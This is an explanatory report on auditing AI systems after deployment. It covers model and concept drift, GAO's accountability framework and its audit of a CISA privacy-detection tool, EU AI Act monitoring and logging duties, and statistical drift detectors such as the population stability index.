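# Auditing AI systems across their lifecycle: model drift, expanding use, new settings and human supervision

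## What it means to audit an AI system over its lifetime

An audit of an AI system is an examination by someone independent of the people who operate it. The auditor compares evidence about the system with stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the operator's own specification, and reports the result. AI systems complicate this because a system can meet every criterion when it enters service and fail them a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. Real-world conditions change, and the training data no longer reflects them. Suppliers release new versions of a model, managers find new uses for it or move it to another site, and the staff who check its outputs may stop catching its errors. An audit over the system's lifetime looks for each of these changes, starting with design records and ending with evidence from daily operation.

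Suppose developers train a model to forecast road traffic using data from 2019, test it on other data from 2019, and find that it forecasts well. Then the COVID-19 pandemic begins and traffic falls sharply. The software runs unchanged and no log records a fault, but the forecasts are now wrong because they still reflect 2019 commuting patterns. Repeating the launch tests on the 2019 data would not reveal the problem, because the model would get the same scores as before.

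The example comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. An expert whom GAO consulted offered it as an illustration, without measurements, so it shows how such a failure can happen but not how often.

### Why launch tests go out of date

Drift is the usual name for what happened to the traffic model, and the word covers two different changes. Each case that a model meets has an input x (the road, the hour, the weather) and a true outcome y (how long the journey really took). The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors:

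P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y | x) describes which outcomes follow from a given input. *Data drift* is a change in P(x) from the baseline, which is the data, test results and model version recorded at the time of approval. *Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now leads to a different true outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters to an auditor. Suppose the traffic model's forecasts are off by an average of 2 minutes for rush-hour trips and 8 minutes for midday trips, because it had few midday trips to learn from. If 80% of trips are in the rush hour, its average error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 minutes. When offices close and the rush-hour share falls to 30%, the average error rises to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 minutes. The error nearly doubles because of data drift, even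 though the model forecasts each kind of trip as well as before. An auditor could detect this change by counting trips by hour. Now suppose that one road took 40 minutes at eight on a Tuesday morning in 2019 and takes 22 minutes today. This is concept drift, and checking the inputs would not reveal it because the input for that trip is identical. The auditor would need the ground truth, which is the measured journey time, to find the 18-minute error. A real pandemic would probably cause both kinds of drift at once.

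Sources define "model drift" differently. GAO defines data drift much as above, but uses "model drift" for a change in the relationship between the data inputs and the prediction outputs. That wording is slightly off, because a model that nobody updates keeps the same relationship between inputs and predictions. The true outcomes for given inputs change instead, which most researchers would call concept drift. Many practitioners use "model drift" more broadly, for any growing mismatch between a deployed model's outputs and the world. An auditor who finds a limit on "model drift" in a monitoring plan therefore has to ask what the operator measures.

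Drift is one of several reasons not to rely on launch tests. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that a deployed system usually combines a model with data collection, infrastructure and human decisions, most of which a benchmark score for the model leaves unexamined. The system's outputs also change how users behave and feed back into its data, and people use systems in ways that nobody tested. Developers can also tune a product to the test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions. This position paper does not measure how often deployed systems fail for these reasons. It supports auditing throughout the life cycle with plausible mechanisms and well-known examples.

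### Criteria and evidence

An auditor has to report whether a system meets written criteria, not just that it "works". The experts at GAO's forum suggested drawing these criteria from the operator's own requirements and internal controls, existing law and regulatory guidance, and established standards in neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and data privacy. They also warned that those standards give too little detail on social and ethical questions, and that people who agree on a principle such as fairness often disagree on how to measure it.

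The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how an audit's finding can depend on the criterion chosen. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool more often produced false positives for Black defendants, wrongly marking them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score carried the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides could cite the same data. An auditor who settles on a criterion only after seeing the results can reach nearly any conclusion, which is a good reason to fix the criteria first and publish them with the finding.

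GAO classifies audit evidence by form. Testimonial evidence comes from interviews or questionnaires. Documentary evidence is existing material, such as contracts, database extracts and performance reports, which can support or contradict the testimony. Physical evidence comes from direct inspection or observation. To audit the traffic model, an auditor might ask the control-room manager whether staff override bad forecasts, pull the override log for the past year, and then spend a morning observing the control room. GAO's auditors also have to judge whether there is enough evidence (*sufficient*) and whether it is relevant, valid and reliable (*appropriate*). For example, ten thousand correct forecasts from 2019 would be plenty of evidence, but they would have little relevance to the model's performance in 2020.

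An auditor's access to evidence depends on who the auditor is. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish *white-box* access to a system's internals and training pipeline, which an organisation's own teams usually have, from *black-box* access, where outside researchers can only submit inputs and study the outputs. Trusted third-party auditors typically get something in between, and regulators get at least as much as they do. An auditor with black-box access can show that a system makes errors today, but without a baseline will struggle to show that it has become worse. Where a public body buys its system from a vendor, GAO recommends that the contract guarantee access to data, models and parameters, since an auditor who arrives later may have no other way to get them.

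### How an audit differs from monitoring

Monitoring means that the operator itself keeps measuring a system while it is in use. How often it should measure depends on how fast the world can change and how much harm a wrong output does. In GAO's example, a model that detects phishing needs closer attention than one that recognises images of an object, because phishing senders adjust their tactics to escape detection, while the object's appearance will hardly change from month to month.

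An outside auditor periodically examines both the system and the operator's monitoring of it, checking whether the operator measures the right thing, whether the figures are correct, and whether anyone acted on them. The auditor may also repeat some of the measurements. Some researchers would merge auditing and monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditing to run continuously, as a statistical estimate of the risk that a system is breaking a stated constraint, because true outcomes in the field arrive late or never and a single score can mislead. Their statistical argument is sound, but somebody independent still needs to check the measurements, because an operator who both sets the alarm threshold and decides whether it has been crossed has an obvious interest in not raising the alarm.

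That check has two parts, because a control can be well designed and still fail in practice. Suppose an operator's plan requires a monthly comparison of forecasts with measured journey times, names the person responsible, and requires a review whenever the average error exceeds five minutes. This is a reasonable control on paper, so its *design* passes. The auditor then asks for the last twelve monthly reports, but only seven exist. Two of them show average errors above five minutes, and there is no record of a review after either one. The control therefore lacks *operating effectiveness*, meaning that it did not work in practice over the period under audit, which the auditor could not have learned from the plan alone.

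GAO divides its questions the same way. On human supervision, auditors ask which procedures the operator has established and then, separately, how far it has followed them.

### The GAO framework

GAO published its framework in June 2021 for federal agencies and, more broadly, anyone who builds, buys or audits AI. It covers a system's design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring. These four phases need not come in strict order, and an operator may retire a system at any point during its operation. Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, described the aim to AFCEA, a US association for defence and intelligence professionals, by asking "how do we not just deploy it and forget it".

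Across the phases GAO lays four principles, with 31 key practices between them:

- *Governance* (nine practices) covers goals, responsibilities, risk management, specifications and legal compliance.
- *Data* (eight practices) covers the origin, reliability and representativeness of the data, both in development and in operation.
- *Performance* (nine practices) covers metrics, testing, bias and human supervision, with separate checks on the components and on the whole system.
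- *Monitoring* (five practices) covers plans for continued measurement, limits on drift, records of corrective action, and decisions to keep, retire or expand the system.

Each practice comes with questions to consider, followed by audit procedures in a fixed order. The auditor collects documents, reviews them, and then interviews the people responsible about any remaining doubts. Three practices bear most directly on failure after launch. Practice 3.9 is to "define and develop procedures for human supervision of the AI system". Practice 4.2 is to "establish the range of data and model drift that is acceptable". Practice 4.5 is to "identify conditions, if any, under which the AI system may be scaled" or expanded. The table summarizes what GAO asks of an auditor for each.

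| Practice | A central question | Collect | Review | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 Human supervision | Has the operator followed its own procedures? | Procedures, workload assessments, test plans, accounts of user experience | Does the system give people accurate information that they can interpret? | Developers, user-experience designers, managers, test users |
| 4.2 Drift | Did the acceptable range come out of a risk assessment? | Monitoring plans that state the range and how the operator chose it | Do the range and the statistical tests suit the risk? | Developers, data scientists, quality engineers, managers |
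| 4.5 Scaling | Which evaluations support the wider use? | Monitoring results, earlier audits, correspondence about limits | Did anyone identify and write down the conditions for expansion? | The same staff as for drift |

The audit procedures rely heavily on documents and conversation, though some also include testing. For individual components, auditors should run test cases through the models to see whether the results reproduce. But the procedures for practice 3.9, for instance, include no experiment on whether supervisors catch errors. An auditor who follows them exactly could learn a lot about how an operator intends to supervise a system but little about how well the supervision works.

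That emphasis probably comes partly from how GAO built the framework. Between February 2020 and June 2021, its staff held 34 interviews, convened a two-day forum of 23 experts from 20 organisations, and reviewed 68 publications, most of them from a literature search that ended in the summer of 2020. GAO counted a practice as "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important. It then sent the draft to the forum participants for comment. GAO's summary calls this step independent validation, which overstates the reviewers' independence, since they included the people whose views had gone into the draft. The process shows that informed people in 2020 agreed on these practices. GAO did not test whether operators who adopt them have fewer failures, and its literature search predates the wide use of chatbots and AI agents.

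*GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, lists what the framework covers: the expansion of systems, porting from one application to another, human supervision, model drift and performance metrics. Few documents of the time treated all of these as questions for an auditor. GAO lists earlier work, including an auditing methodology from the UK's data protection regulator, and cites a guide to auditing machine learning from the audit offices of five European countries, although the article calls GAO's framework the first of its kind.

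The largest gap in GAO's framework, which GAO acknowledges, is that it sets no exact evaluation criteria or acceptable level of performance, because those depend on the use. Under Practice 4.2, the operator chooses a range for drift and the auditor asks whether that range is appropriate, but the framework gives neither of them a number. GAO also doesn't require one format for accountability. Its auditors examine the reasoning behind whatever mechanism an agency has picked, according to FedScoop, a news site on US government technology. This flexibility means the framework can be used in many settings, but auditors have to get their criteria from somewhere else. GAO was soon using it in work on national security, homeland security and justice, and later in an audit of the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

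### Legal and supervisory duties to monitor after launch

Law and supervisory guidance supply some of those criteria. The main texts require or urge operators to monitor, but mostly let them decide how much drift is too much.

In the European Union, Article 72 of the AI Act places the duty to monitor a high-risk AI system on its *provider*, broadly the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 72*, the provider must set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the risks. It must "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and, in Article 14, human oversight. The monitoring plan is part of the technical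 documentation, so an auditor can ask to see it. Providers that already run such a monitoring system under other EU product law can build the new duty into it, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 72*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, amended the Act in the summer of 2026. It postpones the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. It also drops a plan for a binding template for monitoring plans and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

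It is hard to say whether Article 72 already applies. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, and Article 72 is not among the postponed sections. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* therefore records the monitoring duty as in force from that date for Annex I products. But the requirements a provider would monitor against do not apply yet. Under Article 111(2) as amended, the Act also covers high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, that exempts nearly every high-risk system in use in December 2026, and the monitoring duty has little practical force for now.

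The exemption depends on whether a system's design changes, and a system can drift without any design change. A hiring model that enters the market in 2026 and is never modified could fit the labour market worse every year and remain outside the Act's high-risk rules. New units of the same type and model also keep the exemption. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

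In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs how US federal agencies use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deployment. Once it is in use, they must keep testing it and conduct periodic human reviews to check for declining performance and harm to the people affected. OMB gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and told them to stop using high-impact systems that fall short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system through a written determination. These waivers are among the first documents an auditor should collect, because they show where the agency has decided not to apply a safeguard.

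Banking has the longest experience with this kind of audit. In 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They wrote it for credit and pricing models, but its approach to validation applies readily to machine learning. Under the guidance, validators examine whether a model is conceptually sound, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. Monitoring should establish whether changes in products, clients or market conditions mean the model should be adjusted or replaced, and whether any use beyond its original scope is valid. The supervisors also expected "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentive and standing in the bank to force a change. Supervisors revise and replace such guidance, so an auditor of a bank's model first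 establishes which guidance applied during the period being audited.

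## What has to be on record before launch

An auditor needs a baseline to show that a system has become worse. The operator has to save it before the system enters service, because usually nobody can reconstruct it later. Engineers overwrite the old model, the operator deletes old data, staff leave, and nobody can go back and measure the conditions at launch. Each part of the baseline supports different findings, so an auditor who knows which part is missing also knows which findings they cannot make.

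### The parts of a baseline

A baseline starts with a statement of intended use, which names the task, users, population and conditions for which the operator approved the system, along with any uses the operator ruled out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework* suggests that operators make both the intended and the excluded uses public. Suppose a hospital approves a model to prioritise chest X-rays, and two years later an auditor finds the children's ward using it. If the hospital did not specify patients' ages in the approval, the auditor cannot tell whether the ward has gone beyond the intended use.

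The operator also needs a record of *data provenance*, meaning where the training and test data came from, who labelled them, and how the developers cleaned or altered them. If the X-ray model does badly on children, this record would show whether its training data included images of children. Without it, the auditor cannot tell a decline since launch from a weakness that was always there. The record also lets the auditor check that developers kept the training and test data apart. GAO warns that when the two overlap, a model can do well in testing and worse in operation, because it was trained on some of the test cases.

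A frozen reference dataset is a set of inputs with correct answers that the operator keeps out of training and never edits. An auditor runs it through the current system, several times if the system varies its answers as chatbots do, and compares the scores with those at launch. If the scores differ, somebody has altered the software or its settings. If they match but errors in daily use have risen, the cause lies outside the model, as it did with the traffic forecasts. Without the frozen data, the auditor would see the extra errors but could not tell whether the system had changed.

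The record of the model version has to include every setting that affects the output. For example, a tool might screen documents for personal information, score each one from 0 to 1, and flag those above 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would reduce the number of flags without changing the model. If nobody recorded the original cut-off, an auditor who sees fewer flags cannot tell whether people are submitting less personal information or an engineer has raised the cut-off.

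Launch test results need a margin of error as well as a score. Suppose the screening tool caught 46 of 50 test documents that contained personal information, a detection rate of 92%. A year later an auditor tries it on 500 fresh documents, and it catches 430, or 86%. For detection rates p₁ and p₂, measured on separate samples of n₁ and n₂ documents, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the decline is:

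(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The 95% confidence interval for the decline is 6 ± 8 percentage points, so the tool may have become much worse or even slightly better. If auditors repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true decline. If the developers had tested 500 documents at launch instead of 50 and found the same 92%, the interval would be 6 ± 4 points, which is good evidence of a decline. The auditor can't make up for the small launch test by testing more documents now, because even with an unlimited number the margin would stay above 7 points.

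Many operators publish no launch scores. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, an article from the US think tank New America, examines the public list of AI uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Contractors built the vast majority of the tools, and only 16% of those entries included information on performance metrics. DHS may hold more information than it publishes, or may be able to request it from the contractors, but an outside auditor would start with very little performance information.

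The baseline should also contain a monitoring plan that specifies what staff will measure, how often, and who is responsible. Without a set frequency, an auditor who finds two reports in a year cannot tell whether that is too few, and if nobody is named as responsible, it is unclear who failed to act. The remaining parts of the baseline are the acceptable range and the logs.

### Setting an acceptable range

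Staff use an acceptable range to decide when a change in performance is large enough to require action. GAO wants operators to base the range on a component's nature, scope and purpose and on the risks it poses. In practice, operators have to work out the consequences of errors. A limit such as "no more than 10% below launch accuracy" might be too strict for one system and dangerously loose for another, so an auditor cannot judge it from the number alone.

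Suppose the screening tool processes 10,000 documents a month, of which 500 contain personal information that the organisation should remove. Having staff read a document costs $3, so reading all of them would cost $30,000. The tool sends about 1,000 documents to staff, which costs $3,000. Each document that it misses costs the organisation and the people affected an average of $300. If the tool misses a share m of the 500, the monthly cost of using it is:

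$3,000 + 500 × m × $300 = $3,000 + $150,000m

At the launch miss rate of 8%, this comes to $15,000. It reaches $30,000 when m is 18%, the break-even point above which the organisation would do better to have staff read everything. The operator should act before then, since measurements are uncertain and repairs take time. It might investigate at 12% and go back to reading every document at 18%. If the documents contained the home addresses of people in hiding, and a miss cost $3,000 on average, the break-even point would fall to 1.8%, and a tool that misses 8% should never enter service.

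The calculation assumes that staff catch everything they read, and it puts a price on harms that some people would refuse to price. Where a law or a promise to the public sets a stricter limit, that limit applies instead. Writing down the reasoning still lets an auditor challenge each assumption and redo the calculation when conditions change. If the number of documents grows tenfold while the miss rate stays at 8%, the tool will miss 400 a month instead of 40. A range that covers only the miss rate would not trigger a review here, so it is worth setting a limit on the number of misses too.

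### Logs and how long to keep them

Before launch, the operator has to make sure the system logs its inputs and outputs, the model version, and what people did with each output. Developers can rarely add this information afterwards. If someone complains about a decision, the log should show what the system recommended and whether the reviewer accepted it, changed it, or never opened it. Without records of human actions, an auditor cannot tell whether a harmful result came from a bad output or from a reviewer who overruled a good one.

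The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. These must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The fuller text in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring after the system goes on the market. Under Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the intended purpose and for at least six months. The guide *Record keeping* explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. The EU has postponed these duties along with its other requirements for high-risk systems.

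The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an auditor looking for slow drift. If an operator keeps only the minimum, an auditor reviewing the past year in December will find no logs from before June. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to a guide from the vendor Flux Point Studios. An auditor in the fifth year could therefore have the launch test results but almost nothing to compare them with. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" gives the auditor grounds to ask for logs to be kept longer. A sensible minimum would be to keep logs from one audit until the end of the next, and the baseline for as long as the system is in use.

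Privacy is a good reason not to keep everything. The logs of a tool that finds personal information would contain that information, and Article 19 lets data protection law override the six-month minimum. Flux Point Studios advises operators to log no more than the Act's purposes require and to replace identities with pseudonyms where possible. An operator could delete most of the text but keep each record's score, model version and human decision. It would also need to keep a small random sample in full, under restricted access, because an auditor cannot check whether a decision was right without seeing what the reviewer saw.

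### GAO's audit of a privacy tool at CISA

In February 2024, GAO published an audit, GAO-24-106246, that shows what happens when parts of the baseline are missing. It concerned the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS agency that runs Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service companies and governments use to exchange technical details of cyber threats. DHS's *AIS Privacy Impact Assessment* explains that people may submit personal information in or alongside a threat report. CISA uses a language-processing tool, Automated PII Detection, to flag possible personally identifiable information (PII). An analyst then confirms or rejects the flag, and removes the information if it has no direct bearing on the threat.

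GAO had intended to audit both of the AI uses in cybersecurity listed in DHS's 2022 inventory. One was a tool that scores how reliable a threat report is. In July 2023, ten months into the audit and after several interviews and document requests, CISA's staff told the auditors that this tool was not AI. DHS's technology office had reviewed 79 proposed entries for the inventory without checking whether each was correctly described as AI. The office replied that the tool met the inventory's broad legal definition. Both positions may have been reasonable, but auditors need the operator to settle such questions in writing before they plan their work. In December 2024, CISA still listed the tool, under a new name, as an "AI-driven decision tree process".

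For the remaining system, GAO chose 11 of its 31 practices and rated CISA on each using a five-step scale, based on how many of the practice's questions CISA could answer with evidence. CISA fully implemented four: stakeholder involvement, technical specifications, legal compliance and human supervision. It partly implemented five and did not implement the other two. The table lists the seven shortfalls and CISA's subsequent work, as GAO later recorded it.

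| Practice | Rating in 2024 | Shortfall | CISA's later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly | No measure of timeliness, though speed was a goal | Metrics on a monthly dashboard, including false detections and time to release (September 2024) |
| Roles | Partially | General project roles, none specific to the tool | Document defining roles (January 2025) |
| Data sources | Not implemented | No record of the development data | Document describing incoming data (January 2025) |
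| Data reliability | Not implemented | No known assessment | Assessment report (January 2025) |
| Component documentation | Mostly | No proof that CISA had tuned the settings properly | Procedures for tuning (December 2024) |
| System documentation | Minimally | No record of test methods before launch | Procedures for testing (October 2024) |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | Plan covered the larger service, not the tool | Plan with procedures and frequencies for the tool (December 2024) |

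The data findings were the most serious. CISA's officials told GAO that the developers may have used invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The officials could not be sure because the people involved had left and CISA kept records for only three years. Initial development was in 2015, so the records were probably gone well before the auditors started work in September 2022. The officials still considered the data adequate for the tool's purpose, but neither they nor the auditors could check this.

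The test records were also thin. CISA supplied five test reports and seven change tickets, most of which concerned the larger service. Only two reports related to the tool. One covered the human review function, and the other recorded performance tests that CISA ran after the 2018 version was in use. GAO's account does not make clear which version was current. GAO describes the 2018 version as the most recent, but also reports DHS's statement that the latest version had been running for less than six months when DHS compiled the 2022 inventory. It also mentions updates as late as May 2022. An auditor who wanted to compare the tool's performance before and after an update would first have to work out when the updates happened.

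A senior DHS official objected that the department had followed its existing acquisition process, which didn't require so much documentation, and that the tool was older than federal guidance on AI. This is a fair defence of the decisions made in 2015 but a weaker one of the later updates, because by then DHS's own 2020 AI strategy called for continual validation, as GAO pointed out.

CISA did some monitoring of the tool, including tests with synthetic data and privacy reviews. But its written plan covered only the larger service, because officials did not write separate plans for small components. A service can stay online and share threat reports quickly while one of its components misses personal information, so measurements of the whole service might not show the problem. GAO assessed only the planning practice out of its five monitoring practices, and did not examine whether CISA had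 set an acceptable range for drift.

GAO made eight recommendations, seven on the shortfalls above and one on checking the accuracy of the inventory. By November 2025, GAO had marked all eight as closed and implemented. DHS had issued guidance that makes a manager in each of its agencies responsible for accurate inventory entries.

Closing the recommendations did not restore the missing baseline. The document on data sources describes how outside partners submit threat information today, but not what the developers used in 2015. Much of the evidence on data reliability concerns the tool's results, such as its rate of false detections, which measures how often the tool flags something harmless but not how often it overlooks personal information. CISA also told GAO that it regularly tests the tool on samples with various formats of names and numbers. Those tests could measure misses if the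 samples resemble what partners send.

### What the top rating for supervision meant

CISA's staff at first reviewed every submission that contained possible personal information. When the volume grew too large, CISA changed the rules so that the tool would send a record to an analyst only if it contained several types of personal information. The procedures that GAO examined required more than one type in a single field, such as a name and an email address.

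GAO does not report what happens to those records. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Participant Protections* describes automated steps to delete unrelated personal information and human review of "select fields of certain indicators", so software may clean some of the records without an analyst. CISA documented that changes to its screening rules had reduced false alarms, but sending fewer records to analysts can let more personal information through, and the audit gives no figure for how much. According to CISA, the tool learns from the analysts' feedback. It can learn about false alarms from their corrections to flagged records, but not about personal information it never flagged.

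GAO nevertheless rated supervision as fully implemented, based on the questions in that practice. CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate, and had written procedures for analysts and policies to make sure they followed them. This is good evidence that CISA had designed a control. The questions also cover how far the operator has followed its procedures, and on that point the audit cites only documents. The top rating requires evidence that the agency "fully or largely" addressed the questions, so an agency can receive it despite some gaps.

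According to the audit's methods appendix, GAO did not test CISA's reviewers. It collected specifications, workflows, test plans and similar documents, and interviewed officials from three parts of CISA. One GAO analyst then justified each rating and a second checked the justification. The auditors did not give CISA's analysts seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases) or re-read a sample of released records. CISA's own test report on the human review function might have included evidence of how well the analysts caught errors, but GAO does not describe what that report measured. The rating is therefore evidence that CISA had suitable procedures, but it does not show whether its analysts caught the tool's errors.

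Years earlier, DHS's 2016 privacy assessment had acknowledged a "residual privacy risk" that the checks would not always find and remove unrelated personal information, according to FCW's *DHS unveils post-CISA privacy assessment* (2016). DHS planned to assess both the automated and the manual review periodically. An auditor could have asked for the results of each assessment and compared those from before and after CISA narrowed the review.

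The reason for narrowing the rule also needed checking. The service shared about 4.4 million threat indicators and defensive measures in 2018, when CISA introduced the version with the narrower rule, according to the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). By 2022, when GAO's audit began, the figure had fallen to about 0.8 million. These counts are only a rough guide to the analysts' workload, but CISA adopted the rule because volume was high, and that reason may no longer have applied. In 2024 the total passed 10 million, mainly because one company that had joined in March supplied 89% of the public collection. A baseline from before then might not represent the records the tool now receives.

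The inspector general's review did not establish how much personal information the tool and its analysts miss. When asked, CISA officials said no one had shared unrelated personal information with the agency, and they cited the tool and the human review as safeguards. DHS OIG examined 34 unclassified records from 2023 and 2024, but to check their classification and whether CISA had shared them properly and on time. Even if those records had been a random sample and DHS OIG had found no personal information in them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8% with so few records.

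## How drift is detected

Detecting drift requires comparing live data with a stored baseline. Operators usually automate this with a *drift detector*, a statistical procedure that raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. Every detector misses some kinds of change, so an auditor who reads "no drift detected" in a monitoring report has to find out whether the detector could have caught the drift that matters.

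### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

The split of P(x, y) into P(x) and P(y | x), which separates data drift from concept drift, has a counterpart that starts from the outcome:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y) describes how common each outcome is, and P(x | y) describes what the inputs look like among cases with that outcome. Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes:

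- *Covariate shift* is data drift without concept drift, so P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same.
- *Label shift* means that P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, for example, but patients who have it show the same symptoms.
- *Concept drift* is, as before, a change in P(y | x), whatever happens to the inputs.

Label shift usually causes concept drift. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x), so a change in P(y) normally alters P(y | x) as well. For example, the screening tool from the previous section flags about 1,000 of 10,000 documents and catches 460 of the 500 that contain personal information, so 46% of its flags are correct. If the share of documents with personal information rises from 5% to 20%, while documents of each kind look the same as before, the unchanged tool flags about 2,300 documents, of which 1,840, or 80%, contain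 personal information.

Real changes often involve more than one kind of shift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common in an epidemic while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. The epidemic changes P(y) and the new symptoms change P(x | y), so a detector that assumes one of them is fixed can misidentify the shift.

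### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Many detectors use only the inputs, which arrive at once, because true outcomes can take months. No such detector can find pure concept drift, however much data it has. Suppose half of a lender's applicants rent their homes and half own them, and renters default more often. A change in the housing market then reverses the pattern, so that owners default more often, but applicants are still half renters and half owners. For independent cases, the probability that an input-only detector raises an alarm is

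P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(xₙ), summed over all input samples that trigger it

If the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, a detector that monitors only inputs raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Checking the model's predictions as well doesn't help, because the model computes them from the same inputs.

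Banks monitor a model's inputs because outcomes take time to observe. If a lender approves 100 customers and predicts that five will default within 12 months, it has to wait a year to find out whether it was right. In the meantime, it checks whether customers still resemble those in the development data. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe how this check can miss a real change in risk or signal one that hasn't happened. Inflation or higher interest rates can make it harder for people to repay their debts while the inputs to a debt-collection model look stable. Or a new lender might check everybody's credit record for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to each file. A model that uses enquiries as a warning sign would then rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

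An alarm from an input-only detector is therefore a reason to investigate, but finding out whether the model's performance has suffered requires outcome data or a good substitute for it.

### Comparing two samples

The simplest detectors compare a baseline sample with a recent one. The *population stability index* (PSI) is the usual choice in banking. In the US, a high value can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*. An analyst divides the baseline values of a feature into B bins, finds the share of baseline cases qᵢ and live cases pᵢ in each, and calculates

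PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the baseline credit scores fall into four equal bins, and the live scores have moved upwards:

| Bin | Baseline | Live | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln 0.6 = 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.8 = 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.2 = 0.009 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln 1.4 = 0.034 |

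The total is about 0.105. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues trace these limits to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. The limits are now used well beyond banking, though they vary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper limit at 0.2.

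Fixed limits ignore chance. Two samples from an unchanged population will differ a little, and the PSI adds up those differences. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out the correct calibration, which Yurdakul and Naranjo derived. With no drift, a baseline sample of n cases and a live sample of m cases, the quantity PSI · nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so

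expected PSI with no drift ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

With 10 bins and two samples of 200, this is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The PSI would exceed 0.1 in about 35% of comparisons even if nothing had changed. Keeping false alarms to 5% would require a limit of about 0.17. With two samples of 20,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.0017, so differences too small to matter would trigger an alarm. The value of 0.105 from the example is also hard to interpret without the sample sizes. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 15% of the time with 100 cases in each sample, but almost never with 1,000.

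An auditor should also check which version of the formula the operator uses. One version treats the baseline as exact and multiplies the PSI by m alone. Ba found that using this version on two samples of equal size, with five bins, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the customary PSI limits in simulations. With a fixed baseline, ten bins and a live sample of only 50, the PSI reached the "rebuild" limit of 0.25 in 24% of runs without any drift. With a sample of 500 and a real shift, it reached the limit in only 0.03% of runs. They count this as a failure to detect the shift, but the shift's true PSI was 0.1, well below the limit, so the rule worked as written, though the limit itself is doubtful. In their alternative, the operator states the largest tolerable change in any bin's share, such as five percentage points, and a test checks whether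 the change exceeds it. The alarm then depends on a range the operator can defend, and trivial changes in huge samples don't set it off.

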